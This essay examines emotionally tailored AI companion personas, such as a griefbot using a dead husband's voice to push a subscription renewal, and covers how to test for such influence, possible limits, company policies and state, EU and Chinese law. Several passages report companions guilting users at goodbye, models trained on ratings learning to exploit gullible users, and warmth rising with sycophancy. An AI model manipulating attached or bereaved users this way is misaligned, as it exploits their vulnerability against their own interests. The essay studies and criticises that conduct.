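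### Testing people who are grieving or lonely

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues argue that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, so they invented the funds and charities they used. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and at the end participants watched a video and passed a quiz to make sure they understood what had been false. These safeguards seem adequate for someone who has argued about a supplement with a stranger, but they would be much less adequate for a widow who has just learned that researchers used her husband's voice to test whether she would give up £5.

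The case for including such people is that somebody will test on them regardless. Companies routinely give different versions of a product to different users and keep the one that performs better, as Meta did with its AI characters. If a company sells a griefbot without first studying its influence on bereaved people, its customers become the first participants, without ethics committee review or a debriefing.

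A study could avoid most of the financial risk by making the options equally good. The persona would recommend one of two charities or one of two free gifts, chosen at random. If people followed their own persona's recommendation more often than a stranger's, the difference would measure the persona's influence. This wouldn't show whether the persona could talk someone into a bad decision, but researchers could test that with less vulnerable volunteers and small sums that they refund in full.

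Researchers can get consent without revealing every detail of the experiment. A researcher could explain, in person or in a stock voice, that the persona will at some point try to influence a minor choice, without saying when. Some participants would be on their guard, so the test might underestimate the effect. That drawback is acceptable, particularly because a large effect on people who had been warned would be very strong evidence.

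Testing in stages also makes sense. The first participants could be people who are attached to an invented companion and have not had a recent loss. If the effect is substantial, the next group could be mourners who already use a griefbot, because the study wouldn't be introducing them to the voice. Creating a new imitation for someone whose husband died last month would be much harder to justify, and the earlier stages might make it unnecessary. At each stage, the researchers could begin with about 25 people per group and stop if they saw a very large effect, since exposing hundreds more would add little. They would have to plan these checks in advance, because repeatedly testing for significance makes false alarms more likely.

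Ending a study can also distress participants. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout the four weeks, yet sadness at parting still rose most in the last week. Researchers who lend someone a persona should therefore let them keep it for a while afterwards or phase it out gradually. Studying personas that people already use avoids this problem, as long as they don't lose the persona if they leave the study.

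Lonely people may join a study for the conversation and stay despite being upset. Regular contact with a human researcher would help the team notice their distress, but it would also make them less lonely, and perhaps less susceptible to the persona. This distortion of the results is acceptable because the participants' welfare should come first.

### What can simulated users replace?

Simulated users are best suited to testing what the model does. A developer could run the same renewal conversation twice, once with a stored note that the user's husband died in the spring and once with a note that he has retired. If the model brings up the marriage or applies more pressure in the first version, it is using the bereavement. The developer can run thousands of such pairs overnight, varying details such as the date, the user's debt or how many friends the user has, with no risk to anyone. These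 tests can also catch behaviour that nobody wrote into the instructions but that training on user feedback has produced.

In tests with simulated users, developers should trust comparisons more than absolute rates. When Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the same model used manipulative tactics more often. They think this is because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. The 4.7% rate of rule-breaking messages in OpenAI's reliance test also depends on how hard the simulated users push.

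Simulation is much weaker evidence of how people respond. A language model can write what a widow might say when a persona of her late husband asks her for something, but it has no shared history with him, and in a text-only test it doesn't hear his voice. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may lack the changing emotions, irrationality and stubbornness of real people. Developers therefore have reason to investigate when a simulated user gives in, but little assurance that a real person would resist just because a simulated one did.

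Training on real conversations makes a simulator more lifelike. Liu, Chai and colleagues trained their CompanionBench simulator this way, which reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts what real users write, from 40.6 to 17.4. It also became much better at opening up when treated well and withdrawing when treated badly. But only 2.28% of the real messages showed someone disclosing something deep after a good reply, so the team had to generate artificial examples. People who are deeply attached to a persona are probably just as scarce in the data, so a simulator will be least reliable at imitating the users who matter most in a test of emotional leverage.

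Developers can check a simulated user by repeating experiments already run on people. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a hint at something the user would miss kept people talking much longer than a suggestion that leaving would hurt the companion. A simulated user that stays to comfort the companion but ignores the hint is a poor model even of someone who has used a chatbot for only 15 minutes. No comparable results exist yet for people who have used one for years, so the first persona-swap experiments on human volunteers would also give developers data for checking simulated long-term users.

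## What limits could be set, and which exist?

If a persona-swap test showed a large effect, the company could set limits on who chooses the persona, when the persona may speak, what the model learns from, whose likeness the persona uses, who pays for its recommendations, or how the relationship ends. Each of these limits would take away something that some users like, and a determined company could get around most of them.

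### Who chooses the persona, and when it speaks

A company could let only the user choose the persona. The system could still remember facts, but it couldn't change its own face, accent or warmth based on what the user responds to. This limit would rule out Rosenberg's self-adjusting avatars. It would also prevent some changes users would welcome, such as the voice slowing down automatically for someone who keeps asking the assistant to repeat itself. The system could instead suggest the change and make it only if the user agrees.

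A company could evade the rule against automatic tailoring by putting its most compelling character at the top of the menu, or by having the model suggest a warmer voice when the user is likely to say yes. The rule also wouldn't cover the widow, who chose her husband's voice herself. It would miss many of the strongest attachments users have described in interviews, because they are to characters the users designed.

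She would be better protected if the app switched from the persona to a neutral voice for payments, health advice, voting and account closure. She would be asked about the renewal in the neutral voice, and her husband's voice would return afterwards. Payments and closure are the easiest to cover, because the switch can be triggered whenever the software is about to charge a card or delete an account, whatever the conversation is about. Health and voting are harder, because the model would have to detect when, for example, a chat about wine has become advice about drinking. If the neutral voice interrupted every time she mentioned her knees, she would soon look for another app.

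Losing such a persona would be more than an inconvenience for some people. A man with dementia, for example, may take his tablets only when he hears the reminder in his wife's voice. An exception could cover reminders that he set up himself while he was well.

A persona could also persuade the user before the neutral stock voice takes over. It might spend ten minutes talking about how much the two of them enjoyed the series about gardens, then hand over to the stock voice for her answer. To prevent this, the company would have to stop the persona from raising the purchase at all, or leave a gap, such as a night, between the conversation and the question. It could check whether the gap was long enough with a variant of the swap test in which everyone hears the request in the stock voice, but some people have talked to their own persona beforehand and others to a stranger's.

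### What the model learns from

Developers could also stop using engagement as a training reward. A model that isn't rewarded for longer conversations is less likely to learn to plead with users to stay or to use cliffhangers. The product might become duller, since people also leave conversations that are boring or unhelpful, and a developer who ignores those departures will be slower to notice the problem.

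The bigger difficulty is defining engagement. The chatbot that learned to encourage gullible clients was trained on ratings, not time spent. A company could truthfully say that it doesn't train on engagement while training on thumbs-up ratings, renewals or the predictions of a reward model built from either. It could also skip training and release whichever version kept people longest, as Meta did when it compared versions of its AI characters.

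A rule broad enough to cover all this would forbid developers from learning from users' reactions, which would make it hard for them to improve anything. A narrower rule could let them use reactions pooled across many users but forbid them from training or selecting a persona based on one person's reactions. That would stop a system from learning what works on the widow in particular. But the therapist experiment showed that pooled training can still produce a model that identifies people like her, so the company would need to test for that. Customers can't tell from a conversation how a company trained the model, so a regulator would need to see the training records.

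### Whose likeness, and who pays

A ban on imitating real people without their permission would have protected the parents of Qiao Renliang, whose fans made a video imitating him. It would also protect living people whom users copy, such as the man a woman modeled her AI companion on after he rejected her. The ban would mainly burden mourners, because few people have left instructions on whether their voicemails may be used to imitate them.

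Companies could ask people, while they are alive, what limits they want on personas made from their data after they die. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska mention two existing features that let users plan for their death, Facebook's Legacy Contact and Google's Inactive Account Manager. A similar setting could let account holders decide whether anyone may use their messages and recordings to make a persona, who may talk to it, and whether it may sell anything.

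Users could still evade a ban by describing the person to a general assistant. Permission also protects the person imitated more than the listener, because the widow would find her husband's voice no easier to refuse if he had signed a form.

A ban on advertising through a companion deals with that more directly. It would prevent Lindemann's imagined bot from recommending a T-shirt in a grandmother's style. But some people would have to pay for what they now get free, or do without. Bianca, in the story about the imaginary company MaNana, put up with adverts because she couldn't afford €50 a month.

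The ban would have to say what counts as an advert. If the widow asks the persona to suggest a good film, its answer is not an advert if nobody paid for it. But the company might promote its own products without an outside advertiser, or take a commission on whatever she buys. It might also keep the companion free of adverts but use what she tells it to target adverts at her elsewhere. A rule covering any recommendation that earns the company money, and any use of companion conversations to sell things, would close most of these gaps. The company could still show a labelled advert beside the conversation, as long as the persona didn't endorse it in her husband's voice.

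### Leaving and being left

Letting users leave without the persona trying to stop them is probably the limit with the fewest drawbacks. The companion would answer a goodbye with a goodbye, and users would close their accounts on a plain page without the persona's involvement. A few users would miss a playful or clingy character, but they could choose to turn that behavior on. The rule needs one exception, because "goodbye" from someone who has been talking about suicide may mean something else, and a companion should respond to that.

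A company could move the pressure elsewhere, such as to a cliffhanger five minutes before the user's usual bedtime or a notification the next morning saying the companion feels lonely. The rule would therefore have to cover messages sent after the user has left. Outsiders can easily check compliance. De Freitas and colleagues tested each app with 200 stock farewells, and a consumer group could repeat that test every month.

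The last limit would require companies to warn users before retiring a persona and to phase it out gradually. Users could save their conversations, get used to a replacement and say goodbye, as many participants in the four-week trial chose to do. Companies would have to pay to keep old models running. Some of those models would be harmful, so the rule would need to let companies withdraw a dangerous one at once.

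OpenAI already gives users some notice before removing a model from ChatGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies the company's announcements, records that users got 90 days' warning for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. On 23 November, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ordinary chats on 23 December. That model reached ChatGPT on 9 July, so a companion built on it there will have lasted less than six months. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October, it kept the model available to developers through its API, the service that lets other software use its models. A user with some technical skill could rebuild a companion there for a while.

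A company can avoid giving notice by changing the underlying model while keeping the persona's name. The woman who felt that customer service was wearing her lover's face lost him in an update, so a rule requiring notice of a persona's retirement would not have helped her. A bankrupt company may be unable to keep any promise about notice unless it set money aside earlier. A company could also use a gradual ending to sell, by having the persona spend its last month asking the user to upgrade so that it can stay.

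### What OpenAI has promised

The most detailed public promises come from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) committed, as a red line, not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. This red line applies to every product built on its models. A system that learned which of her husband's phrases a widow finds hardest to refuse would seem to cross it.

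A second commitment addresses tailoring directly but covers fewer products. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, from rules that nobody can override to defaults that a developer or user can change. Even hints in the conversation or the user's history can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, customisation and personalisation must never override anything ranked above guidelines. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. A griefbot company that builds on OpenAI's models is bound by the red line on manipulation but not by the limit on personalisation, though OpenAI's separate usage policies still apply.

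OpenAI gives outside developers this freedom partly because, according to the Spec, those who impose "overly restrictive rules on end users" will lose out to competitors. That is a poor assumption for a companion, though it may hold for a tool that helps people write emails. The widow can't take her husband's persona to a competitor, and many people who have complaints about a product stay because of who they talk to there.

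OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is grouped around five values, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The company also dropped most of its detailed style rules. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that style should now depend more on what users prefer, which leaves more room to tailor an AI's manner to its user.

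In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds the red lines unchanged. The main addition for tailored personas is several pages on memory and context. The model should adapt to what it knows about a user without generalising too far from it, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. Mowshowitz summarises one instruction as using such information silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes personalisation harder to see. If the model leaves out an option because of something it stored two years ago, the user may never know to question it.

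Another new passage says a model fails people if it "optimizes for immediate approval" or if it privately decides what they really want. The model should point out things users may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. This is sensible advice for an assistant whose user is about to send an angry email, but it is harder to apply to a companion whose user is about to cancel. "You may regret this on our anniversary" is a consideration the user might have overlooked, and also a plea to stay. This case would have been a useful example to include, since Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

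OpenAI admitted in its 2025 Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Cornelißen quotes the same admission from the 2026 version. On the day that version came out, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to cut "overly flattering language". According to the release notes copied by Releasebot, the change applied to people on free and cheap plans, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same. OpenAI had written rules against flattery long before then, so the update is fairly direct evidence that the product did not fully follow them.

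Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users send messages in a given week that suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still holds for 1.2 billion weekly users, it comes to 1.8 million people. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy are different behaviours, and that the company can train and test them separately. The four-week trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its steering vector made Llama both warmer and much more sycophantic. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI, which uses other methods and can train against flattery while adding warmth, but it suggests that the two will tend to rise together unless someone works to separate them.

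OpenAI has treated teenagers separately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August it clarified which "relational interactions" are appropriate for them.

### Other companies' rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec has widened the difference between the two documents. The constitution tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that a person wouldn't want on reflection, or exploit psychological weaknesses to influence people. Businesses can give Claude another name and personality, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

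In principle, this covers more of the widow's case than a limit on personalisation does, because it applies to the persona's behaviour no matter who designed the character. But it depends on Claude recognising the problem. If a business puts a husband's phrases into the prompt and asks for a friendly renewal reminder, the text may not look like exploitation, and Claude may have no way of knowing that the company's software will read the reminder out in his voice.

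Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars people from impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and with intent to deceive. This rules out a fraudster cloning a grandson's voice but permits a widow's persona of her late husband, because she knows it is artificial.

The most visible limits on companies whose main product is companionship concern age. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors, and in early 2026 it introduced a selfie-based age check, which Mills considers stricter than asking users their age. Italy's regulator fined Replika's maker partly because its age checks were inadequate. Age checks don't limit how a character treats the adults who pass them. In the farewell study, both companies' companions often used manipulative replies.

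A company can also change its own rules at any time, as OpenAI did in August and again in October. Users who disagree can leave, though some may find that emotionally difficult.

### What the law requires

Laws are harder to change. Most laws on AI companions require disclosure or protect people at risk of suicide, and some give extra protection to minors.

| Law | In force | Rules for all users | Extra rules for minors |
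|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | A notice if people could mistake the chatbot for a human; a protocol on suicide and self-harm | A break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content |
| New York's companion law | Since 5 November 2025 | A notice at the start and every three hours; a protocol on suicide and self-harm | None |
| Connecticut SB 5 (companion rules) | From 1 January 2027 | No claiming to be human; notices; a protocol on suicide, self-harm and violence | Bans on romance, on guilt at goodbye and on encouraging dependence |
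| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025 | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability that is likely to cause significant harm | None |

None of these laws restricts tailoring itself. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) doesn't mention memory, cloned voices or engagement. Its strength is enforcement, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and from July 2027 companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

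The bill was once stricter. Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill* reports that the version the state Senate passed would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating user engagement. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies, but the change can be checked against the enacted law, which contains no such ban. An official analysis for the California Legislature says that amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and that the bill lost some supporters as a result.

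A follow-up bill, SB 300, would restore some of the provisions SB 243 lost. Mills reports that it includes measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence, and that it cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists TechNet among the industry groups that opposed it.

### Connecticut's list

Connecticut has gone furthest of the American states compared here. The governor signed Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, into law on 27 May (Connecticut General Assembly, *SB 0005*, 2026). For users under 18, companies must take measures to stop a companion from simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment" when the user wants to leave or delete an account. A companion also may not praise a minor excessively to keep them talking, isolate them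 from family and friends, or suggest that a purchase is necessary to maintain the relationship. Companies may not optimise engagement in ways that disregard these bans.

That list covers several of the replies in the farewell study and comes close to two of the limits above, on exits and on training, but it protects only users under 18. From January, a company whose companion tells a 16-year-old in Connecticut that it will be lonely without her will risk legal action. The companion rules will still allow it to tell an adult the same thing.

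The wording also leaves room for evasion. The ban applies to manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction", and a company could argue that it didn't intend a behaviour its model learned from user ratings. The clause on optimising engagement may cover some of these cases, but the state would still need evidence of what the company trained on. The law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence", a term that the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also highlights. The same analysis notes that Washington's chatbot law includes similar bans for minors.

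Another part of SB 5, in force since 1 October, protects adults but isn't about companionship. A company that sells an AI subscription must give the customer written notice of the main terms, including whether it has discretion to remove features or reduce their quality. It may not charge for a first term or a renewal until the customer has accepted the terms in writing. So if the widow lived in Connecticut and paid for her husband's persona by subscription, the company couldn't renew it just because she agreed aloud when the persona asked. The persona could still ask her to fill in the form, however, and the company could meet its duty to warn her about lost features with one sentence reserving the right to change anything.

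Both states exempt chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, though Connecticut drops the exemption if the business markets the chatbot as a companion. The exemption could leave some tailored personas outside the companion rules. If a film company that makes no companion used a cloned voice for renewal calls, for example, its lawyers could argue that the caller is an exempt customer-service bot. Even if that argument succeeded, laws on fraud or the use of a person's likeness might still apply.

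### Europe's threshold and China's draft

Article 5 of the EU AI Act could apply to a persona tailored to an adult. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

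Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A persona that talked a widow out of her savings would easily meet that threshold, while one that sold someone an unwanted film subscription almost certainly would not. Most of what companion apps do to adults is somewhere in between. Losing a few minutes a day to cliffhangers is trivial for one person, but the Act also counts harm to a group, so a regulator could try to add up the time lost across users.

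The article covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. This helps with tactics a model has learned by itself, but the phrase "purposefully manipulative" seems to make intention matter again. It is also unclear whether bereavement or loneliness counts as a "social situation", since the Act's examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. The Act's separate transparency rules, which Mills reports are now in effect, require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but the widow already knows this.

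China's internet regulator took a different approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. Under the draft, companies were not to make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal. They had to remind users to pause after two hours, stop when a user asked to leave, and give warning before withdrawing a feature. The draft would also have barred services from imitating elderly users' relatives, the most direct attempt in any of these texts to deal with the widow's persona. This would have prevented anyone from using her husband's voice to sell her things, but a 78-year-old who wanted that voice for company would have lost it too. The draft also called for companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, so they would need to monitor intimate conversations closely to protect the people having them.

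The draft therefore included versions of three limits discussed above, on exits, retirement and imitation, and applied two of them to users of any age. American legislators would find much of the draft hard to copy because of both free speech and privacy concerns.

### Google and the state bills

Companies have tried to influence how far these laws go. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could leave out products from Meta and Google. The bills limited who could sue, in some cases to the state's attorney general. They also narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's extra protections, for instance,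 covered only minors who held an account, so a child using a chatbot without one might not be protected by them.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and a representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Google did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its part in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen any model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project accused lobbyists of supplying full bills and using other groups to make support for them look local.

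The similar wording is good evidence that the bills had a common source and that somebody adapted Oregon's law to suit the industry, but it doesn't show that Google wrote them. Companies routinely propose amendments at public hearings, and Connecticut's much stricter companion rules, like the bills in these six states, allow only the attorney general to enforce them. The exemption for chatbots inside other services is harder to defend on its merits, because a teenager can get as attached to a character inside a messaging app as to the same character in a standalone app.

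Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* asks for a federal law to protect minors, with guidelines for AI interactions, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on "gamified rewards", and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. The ban on rewards would restrict one way of keeping children engaged. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that the plan reserves new institutions for the most advanced models and leaves harms it treats as familiar largely to existing law. Emotional leverage over adults would probably be among those familiar harms, and existing consumer law has barely addressed influence that relies on a user's attachment to an AI persona.

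### Free speech, privacy and cost

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to regulate speech, and many state laws on children's online safety have failed because of it. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge. The bill would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots.

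Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could rule on the question. If the replies are speech, Connecticut's ban on "excessively praising" a minor looks vulnerable, because a court would have to decide how much praise is too much. A company could also argue that adults have a right to hear a character beg them to stay, just as they have a right to read a novel with such a scene. That argument is fair if the user asked for a clingy character, but less convincing if the begging is meant to stop a customer from cancelling.

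Companies most often object to rules for minors on privacy grounds. Bagchi told Transformer that nobody can verify a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive", and his group argues that Hawaii's bill could push companies to check ages or collect more data about how people behave. Adults would have to show their face or a document to use a chatbot, which is a real drawback for someone who wants to discuss an illness in private. Rules that applied to users of every age, such as requiring companions to let users leave when they say goodbye, would avoid this problem because companies wouldn't need to know how old anyone is.

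Broad definitions can also block useful products. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier chatbot bill because its prohibitions were so broad that they might have stopped children from using conversational bots at all. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks Connecticut's law may have the same effect, since it appears to cover every general-purpose consumer chatbot, and developers can't reliably prevent a language model from producing a particular kind of reply. This objection is weakened by the fact that the law requires measures that meet industry standards, not a perfect record. But a small company unsure what those standards are may decide it is safer to exclude all teenagers, including those who want help with algebra rather than a romantic companion.

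These objections are strongest against rules about what a companion may say. They are much weaker against rules that an account must close when its owner presses the cancel button, that a stock voice rather than the persona's must take payments, or that nobody may pay for a persona to recommend something. Such rules restrict sales, which governments have long regulated, rather than conversation. Companies could also implement them in ordinary software, because they don't depend on a model recognising manipulation.
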